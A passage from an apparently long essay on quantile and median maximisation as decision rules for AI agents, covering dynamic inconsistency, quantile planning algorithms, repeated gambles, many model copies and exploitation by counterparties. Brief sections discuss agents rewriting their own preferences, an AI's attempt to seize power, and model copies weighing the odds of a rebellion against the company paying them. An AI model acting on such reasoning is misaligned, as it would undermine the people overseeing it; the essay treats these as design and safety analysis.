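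The ultra-choice avoids this waste, because an agent that compares whole policies can see that these two differ only by a dollar. The agent rejects both and takes plan B in both cases. This gives a total chance of loss of about 47%, so the median is 12, and no other policy does better. If the agent had known that it would face the two-stage gamble, it would have planned to take plan A. Armstrong expects a lifetime of choices to make a median maximiser more careful, but here, considering two possible problems together makes the agent bolder.

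Armstrong also argued that there is almost certainly some utility function whose maximiser would follow the same policy. By Bales's reasoning, this is trivial if the utility function can depend on anything. But a more interesting version, which uses Manski's threshold rule, is also true. Let m be the highest median that any policy can achieve. A policy achieves it exactly when its chance of getting at least m is above 50%. An agent with a utility of 1 for m or more and 0 for anything less picks the policy with the highest chance of getting at least m. That chance must be above 50%, so that policy also has a median of m. The same reasoning works for any τ strictly between 0 and 1, with 1 − τ in place of 50%.

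In the two-stage gamble, m is 10. Plan A has an 80% chance of paying at least 10, and plan B has a 48% chance. If the agent escapes the early loss, these chances rise to 100% and 60%. An agent with a cutoff of 10 therefore prefers plan A, the median maximiser's best plan, both at the start and after the first stage, so it carries the plan out.

### What a quantile maximiser would turn itself into

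This suggests what a median maximiser might do if it could rewrite itself. Suppose it can do so before the two-stage gamble and will have all three plans available if it escapes the early loss.

| What the agent becomes | Later choice | Median at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged median maximiser | B | −1,000 |
| Agent bound to plan A | A | 10 |
| Mean maximiser | C | 0 |
| CARA agent, α = 0.01 | A | 10 |
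| Threshold agent, cutoff 10 | A | 10 |

The median maximiser has a strong reason to change, but it wants only to commit itself to plan A. Adopting expected utility would gain it nothing more, and it would regret becoming a mean maximiser. Becoming the CARA agent works as well as committing here because the CARA agent happens to choose plan A. If there were no early loss, the median maximiser would want a successor that took plan B, and the CARA agent would not do what it wanted.

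Similarly, the rank-dependent agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² would pay up to $8.75 to bind itself to its coin flip, but it wouldn't want to become a mean maximiser in general. On the three-plan menu, a mean maximiser chooses plan C over plan A, although the rank-dependent agent values C at 1 and A at 10.

Bales makes a related point about an AI that trains its successor. If the AI has circular preferences, a consistent successor must lack at least one of them, so it may spend resources on changes that the original AI considers harmful. He also doubts that we should expect AI systems to modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

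AI Impacts lists conditions under which an agent would become more coherent on its own. The agent must be able to detect the problem, face a large enough risk of loss, see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to change its own preferences. An agent with circular preferences may fail the third condition, because it sees each trade that costs it money as an improvement. A sophisticated median maximiser easily meets that condition, since it can foresee its reversal and would pay almost $1,010 to prevent it. It may not face a large enough risk of loss, though, because the reversal occurs only for certain probabilities. The change would also have to be hard to undo, because after escaping the early loss, an agent with its old preferences would want plan B again.

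The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* goes further and suggests that the agents most stable under reflection may be ones that violate Independence. Like Machina and McClennen, it would have the agent carry out its plans and give up separability. But a median maximiser that rewrites itself could keep separability by becoming the threshold agent in the table, which carries out its plans, treats each later choice afresh and satisfies Independence. So self-modification might well turn a quantile maximiser into an expected-utility maximiser. That wouldn't make it more sensible, because the threshold agent still ignores how far it falls short of the threshold.

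### Prediction and advice

The coherence argument is a weak basis for predicting how trained systems will behave. AI Impacts notes in its reconstruction of the argument that the situations in which an agent would lose out may never arise, and an AI company has little reason to train against losses that don't happen. A quantile maximiser that did face such situations would have reason to commit to its plans, but not to switch to maximising expected value.

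Training gives a better reason to expect something like expected-utility maximisation. *Math for AI safety* points out that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so gives them an explicit objective. This pressure exists whether or not anyone tries to exploit the system, but it pushes the system towards whatever the developers reward, which could be a high median instead of a high average. Nobody can yet reliably predict from the training process what an AI will in effect maximise, and researchers are still testing whether current language models satisfy the four axioms, for example in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026).

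The argument is more useful as advice to designers, who can choose the decision rule in advance and have no good reason to choose one that makes an agent give up resources to restrain its later self. A designer who wants a quantile maximiser should therefore have it choose whole policies, or give it a fixed cutoff, rather than letting it recalculate the quantile at every step.

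## Planning over many steps

A quantile maximiser that commits to a whole policy never abandons its plan, but it first has to find the best policy. There are usually far too many policies to compare one by one. For example, if a task has ten steps, and each step offers two actions and has two possible results, a policy has to cover 1,023 decision points, so there are 2^1,023 possible policies, a number with 308 digits.

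Planners usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities. A planner can then use dynamic programming, which finds the best action at each of the last decision points, replaces each point with the value of that action, and repeats this one step earlier until it reaches the first step. For the ten-step task this takes 1,023 comparisons.

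### Why working backwards suits the mean

The shortcut is safe for means because of the law of iterated expectations, under which the average of the averages is the overall average:

E[X] = E[ E[X | what happens first] ]

In the two-stage gamble, the agent has a 20% chance of losing $2,000 and otherwise chooses between plan A and plan B. Plan B has a mean of −$392.80 at the second stage. Replacing the plan with that mean gives 0.2 × −$2,000 + 0.8 × −$392.80 = −$714.24, which is the mean of the whole gamble with plan B.

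The same substitution fails for medians. If we replace plan B with its median of 12, the whole gamble becomes a 20% chance of −2,000 and an 80% chance of 12, which has a median of 12. The gamble's true median is −1,000. A planner that works backwards with medians therefore chooses plan B, although plan A gives the better overall median.

The planner goes wrong because a branch's median doesn't show how likely the branch is to end below that median. If plan B had only a 1% chance of its loss, its median would still be 12, but the total chance of a loss would be 20.8% and the overall median really would be 12.

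To fix this, the agent can either keep the quantile of the total as its objective and store more than one number for each state, or change the objective so that working backwards gives the right answer by definition.

### Maximising the quantile of the total

*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) takes the first route. Its planner stores the best achievable τ-quantile in each state for every τ between 0 and 1, even if the agent is maximising only the median of its final total.

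It helps to think of τ as a budget for bad luck. For a plan to have a median of at least z, the chance of anything worse than z must be below 0.5. The planner divides this budget among the possible next states. If state i has probability pᵢ and the planner lets a share qᵢ of its outcomes fall short, this uses up pᵢqᵢ of the budget. The value of an action is then

v(s, τ) = max over q of the lowest rᵢ + v(sᵢ, qᵢ), with p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ ≤ τ

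where rᵢ is the reward for moving to state i. States with qᵢ = 1 don't count towards the lowest value, because the planner has written them off completely. The agent picks the action with the highest value. When it arrives in state i, qᵢ becomes its new τ.

To find the best division, the planner starts with every qᵢ at zero and repeatedly spends budget on whichever state has the lowest value. In the two-stage gamble, that is the early loss, and writing it off costs 0.2. The other branch is worth 10, because plan A guarantees that much. Raising it to 12 would require plan B and therefore a q above 0.4, which would bring the total cost above 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. This gives the answer for every τ at once:

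| τ at the start | Value of the gamble | Choice after escaping the early loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | −2,000 | makes no difference |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.52 | 10 | A |
| Above 0.52 | 12 | B |

Writing off the early loss uses 0.2 of a median maximiser's budget of 0.5, which leaves 0.3. The branch where it escapes the loss has a probability of 0.8, so its τ on that branch is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If it escapes the loss, it therefore acts as a 0.375-quantile maximiser and takes plan A, as it planned.

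If rewards are whole numbers within a fixed range, the computation grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Otherwise the stored values can become exponentially complicated, so Li and colleagues suggest rounding the rewards or storing values for only, say, 10,000 levels of τ.

*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* presents a planning method that doesn't require storing values for every τ. The planner picks a cutoff, finds the policy with the highest chance of exceeding it, and raises the cutoff if that chance is above 1 − τ or lowers it otherwise. Each round is an ordinary expected-utility problem for a threshold agent, except that the planner must track how much the agent has earned so far. For the two-stage gamble, 18 rounds would find the best median to within a cent.

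This kind of planning is easier for quantiles than for expected shortfall. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) corrects some technical errors in Li and colleagues' method and proves that a version of it works for quantiles. It also shows that a popular method of the same kind for expected shortfall can produce the wrong policy, however finely the risk levels are divided. Expected shortfall is the lowest average that can be produced by reweighting the outcomes within certain limits. The faulty method in effect lets the agent choose its actions after seeing the weights, which can make its prospects look better than they are. Several papers had relied on this method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that track the agent's accumulated reward don't have this fault.

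### Learning from experience

So far we have assumed that the planner knows every probability, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate values from its experience. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) gives the first reinforcement learning method proven to find a policy with the best quantile of the total. Earlier methods for related objectives assumed that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, which is generally false for quantiles.

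The algorithm stores a value for each state, action and quantile level τ. After each step it draws a random level between 0 and 1, looks up the next state's value at that level, and adds the reward just received. It treats the sum as one sample and takes the τ-quantile of many such samples as its new estimate.

In the two-stage gamble, the samples would be −2,000 with 20% probability, 10 with 32% and 12 with 48%. The 10s come from values of u up to 0.4, for which plan A is best, and the 12s from higher values, for which plan B is best. The quantiles of the samples, including the median of 10, match the table above. No single plan produces this distribution, but each of its quantiles is the highest that any plan can achieve.

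The algorithm doesn't need the probabilities as input, because more probable outcomes occur more often in its samples. Hau and colleagues tested it only on problems small enough to list every state, where it did better than earlier algorithms. Using it to train an agent that browses the web or writes software would be much harder, because such an agent has too many states to list and would have to learn values for every τ.

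### What an observer can predict

An agent that maximises a quantile of its total can behave differently in two situations that look the same from outside. The table shows how two such agents choose between plan A and plan B.

| Earlier in the task | τ began at 0.5 | τ began at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | τ is 0.5, takes B | τ is 0.4, takes A |
| Escaped a 20% chance of losing $2,000 | τ is 0.375, takes A | τ is 0.25, takes A |
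| Missed a 20% chance of winning $10,000 | τ is 0.625, takes B | τ is 0.5, takes B |

Suppose the first agent takes plan A after escaping the loss, and the second takes plan B after missing the prize. An auditor who sees only the current step will conclude that the second agent is bolder, when in fact the first is. In principle, a quantile maximiser's choices reveal its τ, but only to someone who knows which risks it has already faced, including those that never materialised.

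As Li and colleagues explain, the agent becomes more conservative after doing well and more aggressive after doing badly. This could be dangerous, because an AI agent that has fallen behind may take a risk it refused an hour earlier.

The worst case is a branch that the planner can ignore and still achieve its overall quantile. The algorithm gives such a branch a τ of 1, so the agent picks whichever action has the best possible outcome, however unlikely. If the median maximiser suffered the early loss and then had to choose from the three-plan menu, it would take plan C, even if plan C lost a million dollars the other 99% of the time. The objective allows this because nothing that happens after the early loss can affect the overall median. A designer could therefore give the agent a more sensible rule for those branches without lowering its median, and should do so.

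A designer can also make the agent easier to predict by recording its current τ. The state and the current τ together determine the next action of Li and colleagues' agent, so anyone who can read both doesn't need the rest of the history to predict it. But this only helps if the agent runs the algorithm itself. A neural network that had learned to behave like a quantile maximiser might not store its τ anywhere a developer could find.

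### Applying the quantile at each step

The second repair changes the objective. In the model of de Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, the agent applies the same τ at every step, to the value of its next situation and not to its final total. De Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2025), in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, extend the model to cases where chance as well as the agent's choice determines the next state. The recursive equation is

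v(x) = max over y of { u(x, y) + β Q_τ[v(x′)] }

Here x is the current state, y is the action, u is the immediate utility, β is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and x′ is the next state, which is uncertain. An expected-utility maximiser would use the same equation with an average in place of Q_τ.

De Castro and Galvao prove that these preferences are dynamically consistent. This means that if two plans give the agent the same thing now, and one is at least as good in every situation that could arise at the next step, then that plan is at least as good today. The result holds because a quantile never falls when some values improve and none get worse. An agent that plans backwards with this equation therefore has no reason to abandon its plan later. De Castro and colleagues also show that the equation has a unique solution, and that solving it step by step gives the same result as optimising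 over whole plans.

Economists also like the quantile model because it separates how much risk people accept from how willing they are to shift spending between years. The standard model uses a single utility function for both, whereas here τ determines the first and u the second, so researchers can estimate them separately. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (Liu, de Castro and Galvao, 2026) does this with US consumption data and finds slight risk aversion. But the agent adds utilities from different steps, so u has to be more than a ranking. The model therefore loses some of what made quantiles attractive for outcomes that are hard to put numbers on, which is that they need only a ranking.

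In the two-stage gamble, with no discounting and money paid only at the end, the agent values plan B at 12 if it reaches the second stage. At the start it sees a 20% chance of −2,000 and an 80% chance of a situation worth 12, so it values the whole gamble at 12. It never changes its mind, so it wouldn't pay a trader to remove plan B, but it accepts a plan with a 52% chance of disaster.

The problem gets worse with more steps. Suppose a task has three stages, each with a 40% chance of a disaster that ends the task. The median result of the last stage is success, so the agent values reaching that stage as highly as success. The same holds for the second stage and the first. This kind of median maximiser therefore treats the task as completely safe, although the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%. An agent that maximised the median of its total could accept only one such stage, because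 surviving it would reduce its τ to about 0.17.

A lower τ delays the problem but doesn't prevent it:

| Number of stages | Total risk at 40% per stage (looks safe if τ = 0.5) | Total risk at 4% per stage (looks safe if τ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 33.5% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 98.3% |

To keep the total risk below 5% over 100 steps, a designer would need a τ of about 0.0005. The agent would then reject any step with a risk of disaster above 0.05%, even in a task with only one step. I think this is the main objection to the per-step rule for AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions in a task. Dynamic consistency guarantees only that the agent will stick to its plan, even if the plan is reckless.

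### The length of a step

The per-step rule's valuation also depends on how the gamble is divided into steps. If both stages were resolved at once, with plan B fixed in advance, the per-step agent would value the gamble at −1,000 instead of 12.

A quantile-maximising agent's choice can depend on how often it reviews its position. Suppose a share's yearly return follows a normal distribution with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and cash returns nothing. The 0.4-quantile of the yearly return is about 2.9%, so an agent that maximises this quantile and reviews its portfolio once a year buys the share. The daily return has a mean of about 0.03% and a standard deviation of about 1.26%, so its 0.4-quantile is about −0.29%, and the same agent holds cash if it reviews its portfolio every day. Over short periods, the random part of the return is much larger than the average gain, so every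 quantile clearly below the median is a loss.

*Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2021) studies an investor who trades continuously and wants the highest τ-quantile of their wealth on a fixed date. The investor faces a related difficulty because the portfolio plan that is best today will generally not look best later. The result therefore depends on how the investor treats their future choices.

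A naive median maximiser, which re-plans at each step without expecting to change its plan again, takes unlimited risk as the final date approaches. It ends up with a lower median wealth than a sophisticated investor, which takes its own later choices into account. A resolute maximiser, which keeps to its original plan, may hold arbitrarily large amounts of risky assets, and its final wealth has a ceiling.

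For sophisticated investors, He and colleagues look at strategies in which the sum invested is a linear function of wealth. If τ is below 0.5, the only stable strategy of this kind is never to invest in risky assets, and if τ is above 0.5, there is none. A median maximiser has many stable strategies, each of which protects a chosen level of wealth and puts everything above it into the Kelly portfolio, which has the highest long-run growth rate. Lowering the protected level raises the median but makes the worst possible result worse.

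In this setting, a designer can't use τ to move an agent gradually from cautious to bold. Investors with a τ of 0.01 and 0.49 behave identically, and the protected level, which doesn't depend on τ, determines how much risk a median maximiser takes. A per-period rule avoids the inconsistency, as He and colleagues note, but it still depends on the length of the period.

### Rules that pass every test

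It would be convenient to have a rule that depends only on the overall probabilities and also works backwards without error. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, show how few such rules there are. They consider rules that give every gamble a sure equivalent, never rank a gamble below one that always pays less, and satisfy four further conditions:

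- Law invariance: two gambles with the same overall probabilities have the same value.
- Time consistency: replacing each later situation with its value leaves the value of the whole gamble unchanged.
- Relevance: any possible loss, however small or unlikely, makes a sure zero worse.
- Cash invariance: adding a sure amount to every outcome adds exactly that amount to the value.

Only the entropic rules satisfy all of these. They value a gamble X at

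−(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)]

which is the sure amount that a CARA agent finds exactly as good as X. If α is zero, the formula becomes the mean. If α is infinite, it becomes the worst possible outcome, so τ = 0 is the only quantile rule that passes. A negative α gives a rule that seeks risk.

We can check this on the two-stage gamble with α = 0.001. At the second stage, plan B is worth about −519. A gamble with a 20% chance of −2,000 and an 80% chance of −519 is worth about −1,037, and we get the same value if we assess the original gamble with plan B in one step. Plan A gives about −820, so the agent chooses plan A at the start and still chooses it later.

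The proof breaks large gambles into tiny ones. Suppose we know how a rule values a coin flip for a very small sum. By repeating such flips and stopping at the right moments, we can imitate any gamble with limited payoffs as closely as we like. Time consistency then fixes the value of the large gamble, so rules can differ only in how they value the tiny flip, which α describes.

| Rule | Law invariance | Time consistency | Relevance | Cash invariance |
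|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, CARA or worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected utility with square-root utility | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rank-dependent, linear utility, r(p) = p² | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Median of the total | yes | no | no | yes |
| Median at each step | no | yes | no | yes |

Maximising the median of the total is not time-consistent. Taking the median at each step avoids this problem, but it is not law-invariant, because its value depends on how the randomness is divided into stages.

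The result narrows the choice to CARA mainly because it assumes cash invariance, though it is sometimes taken to show that consistent planning itself requires CARA. Kupper and Schachermayer's other theorem replaces cash invariance with strict monotonicity and some continuity. Every expected-utility rule with a continuous, strictly increasing utility function then qualifies. A designer who accepts an agent whose caution changes with its wealth can therefore have it plan consistently without CARA.

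Wu, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Conditional generalized quantiles based on expected utility model*, study a broad family of rules that weigh overestimates against underestimates, as a quantile does, but can give larger errors disproportionate weight. They find that in this family, too, only the entropic rules are dynamically consistent. The whole family satisfies a weaker condition called sequential consistency, which roughly means that if an agent is certain to find a gamble acceptable tomorrow, it finds the gamble acceptable today. A median maximiser can reverse its preference in the two-stage gamble without violating this condition, because the outlook is good in one branch and terrible in the other.

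### What dynamic programming can optimise

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask which objectives ordinary dynamic programming can optimise exactly in every problem with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They start from the algorithm rather than from the properties of a good rule. They let the planner store the full distribution of future rewards for each state, as in distributional reinforcement learning, provided it keeps only the best action at each point.

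They show that such an objective must have two properties. The first is Independence, because the best action in one branch can't depend on what would have happened in another. The second is that adding the same sure amount to two gambles never reverses their order, because the best action can't depend on how much the agent has already earned. Among objectives that change smoothly with the distribution, only expected utility satisfies Independence, and only the mean and the exponential utilities, which include CARA, satisfy both.

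Quantiles violate Independence, which is enough to rule them out even though they don't change smoothly enough for this theorem to apply. Storing the full distribution doesn't help, because the planner has already discarded plan A by the time it reaches the first step of the two-stage gamble.

The methods that do maximise the quantile of the total are consistent with this because they enlarge the state to include the agent's current τ or its earnings so far, which ordinary dynamic programming leaves out. Marthe and colleagues point out that adding accumulated earnings makes planning take much more computation. An expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility needs this extra computation too, so it isn't unique to quantiles.

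CARA loses some of its advantage when later rewards count for less than earlier ones, as in much of reinforcement learning. Marthe and colleagues note that dynamic programming can still optimise an exponential utility, but only if the planner uses a different degree of risk aversion at each step. The agent's choice then depends on which step it has reached as well as on its options. An observer would need to know the step number to predict the agent's choice, but would still need far less information than for a quantile maximiser.

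## Repeated gambles and many copies of one agent

Combining gambles makes planning harder for a median maximiser, but it can make the agent's choices more sensible. Suppose a bet costs 0.3 and pays 1 with probability 0.4. A single bet gains 0.1 on average, but it loses 0.3 in 60% of cases, so its median is −0.3 and the median maximiser refuses it. But 100 independent bets have a median of 40 wins, and so a median gain of 40 − 30 = 10, so the agent accepts them as a bundle.

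| Rule | Value of one bet | Value of 100 independent bets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 10 |
| Median | −0.3 | 10 |
| 0.01-quantile | −0.3 | −1 |
| Linear utility, r(p) = p² | −0.14 | 7.2 |
| Worst case (τ = 0) | −0.3 | −30 |
| CARA, α = 1 | −0.0085 | −0.85 |

The 0.01-quantile maximiser still refuses a bundle of 100 bets but accepts one of roughly 130. The worst-case agent refuses bundles of any size, because every bet might lose. The CARA agent also refuses bundles of any size, for reasons that go back to a theorem of Paul Samuelson's.

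### How far the median can be from the mean

*Median utility rather than mean?* gives a general bound:

|median − mean| ≤ mean absolute deviation ≤ standard deviation

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between the outcomes and their mean. The first inequality holds because the mean can't be further from the median than the outcomes are on average, and no point has a smaller average distance to the outcomes than the median.

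One bet has a standard deviation of 0.49. The total of n independent bets has a mean of 0.1n and a standard deviation of 0.49√n, so the mean grows faster. The median is always within one standard deviation of the mean, so for 100 bets it is between 5.1 and 14.9. From 25 bets on, it must be positive.

The bets have to be at least nearly independent, because otherwise the spread can grow as fast as the mean. The √n formula also requires a finite variance. When a commenter objected that real distributions may not have one, Armstrong answered that the mean absolute deviation still bounds the gap as long as the mean exists. The agent also has to judge the bets as a bundle. If it decides on each bet separately, after seeing the result of the last, it refuses all 100.

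### Small risks that add up

Repetition doesn't help if the agent can stop just before the risk of a loss is high enough to change the median. Suppose each use of a shortcut saves $1 but carries an independent 1% chance of a disaster that costs $1,000. The chance of at least one disaster in k uses is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 49.5% for 68 uses and just over 50% for 69. A median maximiser therefore plans 68 uses. Its median gain is $68, but on average it loses $612.

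The agent makes the same plan if it has 10,000 opportunities to use the shortcut. The gap between median and mean is $680, which is still within Armstrong's bound of one standard deviation (about $820), but that bound is too loose to offer any protection. A lower τ helps more. With τ = 0.05 the agent plans five uses, and with τ = 0.01 it plans none.

Even the limit of 68 uses holds only if the agent keeps to its original plan. If it makes a new plan after each success, it always allows itself another 68 uses and never stops. By the 300th use, the chance that it has caused a disaster is 95%.

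Armstrong would reply that a real agent faces many other risks, and this is partly right. Suppose the agent's other income follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $5,000. One use of the shortcut then lowers its overall median by about $9, so the agent doesn't start using it. But if the disaster cost a billion dollars instead of $1,000, one use would lower the median by only about $62, so the agent would accept the 1% risk of losing a billion dollars to save $100. Background uncertainty makes the median behave like the mean only for losses that are small compared with that uncertainty, and people worry most about larger losses.

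### Samuelson's result

People often refuse a single bet but accept a long series of the same bet. Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take 100 such bets. Thoma finds both answers sensible. The 100 bets together win $5,000 on average and have about a 0.04% chance of losing money overall.

In 1963 Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser can't give both answers if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the series. After 99 bets, the agent would rather skip the last one however much money it has, so by Independence it prefers a series of 99 bets to a series of 100. By the same reasoning, it prefers 98 bets to 99, 97 to 98, and so on down to none.

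An expected-utility maximiser can still reject a single gamble but accept a long series of such gambles if it becomes less risk-averse as it gets richer. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. An agent with square-root utility prefers the certain cure if it faces the choice once, but prefers the gamble if it must choose one policy for more than 2,540 repetitions. An agent with logarithmic utility switches at about 5,060 repetitions, and a rank-dependent agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² switches at about 320,000.

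A CARA agent never switches from refusing a single bet to accepting a series of them. Its choices don't depend on its wealth, so if it refuses a bet once, it refuses it at every wealth level, which meets Samuelson's condition. The sure amount it finds as good as n independent copies of a bet is exactly n times the sure amount for one. With α = 0.01, one of Samuelson's bets is worth −$35.54 to the agent, and 100 of them are worth −$3,554. It would therefore pay more than $3,500 to avoid a series that almost always wins thousands of dollars. Nearly all of this aversion comes from series with about 95 losses, which in practice never happen.

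This is part of the stability that Forethought counts in CARA's favour, but any utility function under which an agent refuses a bet at every level of wealth gives the same protection for that bet.

### The long-run argument against risk aversion

According to the long-run argument, most other cautious agents should act as if they were risk-neutral. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao applies this argument to moral choices. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all, and another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second. But over 100 such emergencies, always taking the risk has only about a 1.8% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing the certain option.

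Zhao argues that everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer the risky policy over a long enough series, and that each choice should conform to the series of choices one prefers. The argument doesn't rely on that small percentage, because a risk-averse agent may give unlikely bad results extra weight.

Thoma uses a similar argument against Buchak's theory. With linear utility and r(p) = p², one of Samuelson's bets is worth −$25, but a series of three or more has a positive value, and 100 bets are worth about $4,155. So an agent that plans over a lifetime of risky decisions treats small gambles almost exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would.

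A defender of Buchak could let the agent frame its decisions more narrowly. Thoma replies that we could then infer little about behaviour from r. The same agent would refuse Samuelson's bet if it considered its decisions two at a time but accept it if it considered them three at a time. To predict an AI agent's choices, an auditor who knew its r exactly would still need to know how it groups its tasks. Framing decisions more broadly can even reverse the theory's recommendations. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) find that Buchak's model becomes risk-seeking on one natural way of setting the Allais gambles in the context of a whole life.

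The defender could instead deny that the agent can commit itself to the whole series. Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, treats the long series as a game between the agent's time-slices. Each slice wants the others to accept their gambles but prefers to refuse its own, so the agent can end up refusing a series that it wanted to accept. This explains why a cautious agent might stay cautious, but it gives a designer little reason to build one.

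Wilkinson raises a better objection. The convergence happens only if the series is long enough, and the length required depends on the stakes. If one decision matters far more than all the others together, the others can't average out its risk. Wilkinson's example is a political leader deciding whether to start a war. An AI's attempt to seize power would be another, so a lifetime of small gambles gives the AI little reason to be bold when deciding whether to make that attempt.

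Wilkinson's theorem for rank-dependent agents assumes that r is continuous. The median's r jumps at 0.5, but the proof only needs r to be continuous at 0 and 1. The long-run argument therefore applies to every quantile maximiser with τ strictly between 0 and 1, provided that the choice is between repeating one option every time and repeating the other. It doesn't apply to the shortcut example, because the agent there could stop after 68 uses.

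### Many copies

An agent that faces a gamble only once may have copies that face it too. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues from this possibility, assuming evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what choosing it would be evidence for. If other agents reason as I do, my choosing a risky option is evidence that they will choose it too, so I am in effect choosing for all of us. If I care about the total result and our gambles are independent, I should prefer that we all take the option with the highest mean.

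Wilkinson considers similar decision-makers scattered through a universe that may be infinite. The argument is much less speculative for AI models, because thousands of instances of one model may run at the same time, and they will often make the same choice when given the same problem. Some of them could also agree on a policy, in which case the argument doesn't need evidential decision theory.

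The argument works only if each copy cares about the others' results. Copies that all want more paperclips in the world care about the total, but a copy that cares only about its own income has no direct reason to consider what the others win.

Forethought's claim that the many-copies argument leaves CARA agents unmoved is true if every copy cares about the same total and all the gambles are independent. It can fail if either condition does:

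- Suppose 100 CARA copies with α = 0.01 care only about their own income. Each takes one of Samuelson's bets, and they split the winnings equally. Each copy's share is worth about $49 to it, while the bet on its own was worth −$35.54. Sharing makes the group much bolder than any of its members.
- Suppose two CARA copies care about their combined resources. Each has an independent 50% chance of a successful rebellion. The company will pay both copies or neither, and they put the chance of payment at 51%. If both rebel, at least one succeeds with 75% probability, so no wage is high enough to make them cooperate.

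In the second example, cooperation would still be the better option if the two rebellions always succeeded or failed together, because the chance of success would then stay at 50%. This may be more realistic, since the copies have the same abilities and face the same defences. But a company that relies on wages to deter rebellion has to consider the chance that at least one copy succeeds, not just the chance that a particular copy does.

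### Copies that share errors

Suppose 100 instances each take the bet that costs 0.3, and all rely on the same belief, which may be right or wrong. They will all win or all lose, so together they are making one bet 100 times larger. The total has a 40% chance of being a gain of 70 and a 60% chance of being a loss of 30, so the mean is still 10 but the median is −30.

Partial correlation also limits how much the risk can average out. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average result is

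σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding copies shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.1, even a million copies spread their risk no better than ten independent bets would.

Wilkinson allows for correlated results, but assumes that the correlation fades towards zero as agents get more distant. That is plausible for luck, but much less plausible for instances of one model, because the millionth copy is as likely to have a given flaw as the second. The assumption may be doubtful even for Wilkinson's distant agents. One agent's choice is evidence about the others' choices because they reason the same way, so a mistake in its reasoning is probably in theirs too.

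Shared errors are especially dangerous with a median maximiser. Suppose 1,000 instances each use the shortcut once. The disasters could be independent, or there could be a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every instance fail.

| 1,000 uses of the shortcut | Independent disasters | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of disasters | 10 | 10 |
| Median number | 10 | 0 |
| Number as weighted by r(p) = p² | 11.8 | 19.9 |
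| Chance of at least one | 99.996% | 1% |

A mean maximiser treats the two cases alike if each disaster adds the same harm. The rank-dependent agent ranks the shared flaw as worse, as most people probably would. The median maximiser ignores the flaw, even with a million instances. Its rule restrains the whole group only if the disasters are independent and the group makes a single plan. If each of the 1,000 instances applies the rule to itself, together they will plan 68,000 uses, with about 680 disasters on average.

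A company that runs very many copies of a model therefore needs more than one attitude to risk. Small independent gambles average out across the company's accounts, so it has good reason to want the copies to be nearly risk-neutral about them. Shared errors don't average out, and a copy can't recognise them from its own gamble, which carries a 1% risk whether the error is shared or independent. The company has to control the shared risk from outside, for example by capping the total number of uses. Starting with a few copies will also help if the flaw appears immediately, but not if it appears only in a rare situation that all the copies will meet at once.

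## Manipulation by others and behaviour in games

An agent that works for a company will deal with suppliers, customers and other agents, and some of them will design offers to exploit its decision rule. The two-stage gamble took advantage of how a median maximiser's preferences change over time, but a median maximiser can lose far more by signing a single contract.

### Contracts with the loss in the tail

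Suppose a median maximiser controls $10,000. A counterparty offers it a contract that pays it $1 with 51% probability and otherwise takes the full $10,000. Signing raises the agent's median gain from $0 to $1, so it signs, and the counterparty gains about $4,900 on average.

A counterparty can exploit any quantile maximiser with τ above 0 by paying it to accept a chance of ruin below τ. If the counterparty doesn't know τ, it can assume a low value. For example, every agent with τ above 0.01 will accept a 1% chance of ruin in return for $1, and the counterparty still gains about $99 on average.

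Suppose a contract pays $1 but has a 49% chance of losing $100. An agent that maximises the median of its total payoff would accept one such contract but refuse a second, independent one, because the chance of at least one loss would rise to 74%. But if the counterparty ties 100 of these contracts to the same event, the bundle has a median payoff of $100, so the agent would sign all of them.

If both sides agree about the probabilities, no such contract works on a mean maximiser, because any transfer that raises the agent's mean lowers the counterparty's. Such contracts also fail on the CARA agent and on the rank-dependent agent with linear utility and r(p) = p², because neither ever values a gamble above its mean. With linear utility, a counterparty can profit from selling an agent a gamble only if r(p) is greater than p for some p. For a median maximiser, r(p) is 1 for every p above 0.5,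 so it treats a 51% chance as a certainty.

Cautious agents can still lose money on average by getting rid of risks. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 would sell plan C, which is worth $100 on average, for just over $1, though the sale can't ruin the agent.

### Firms that sell gambles

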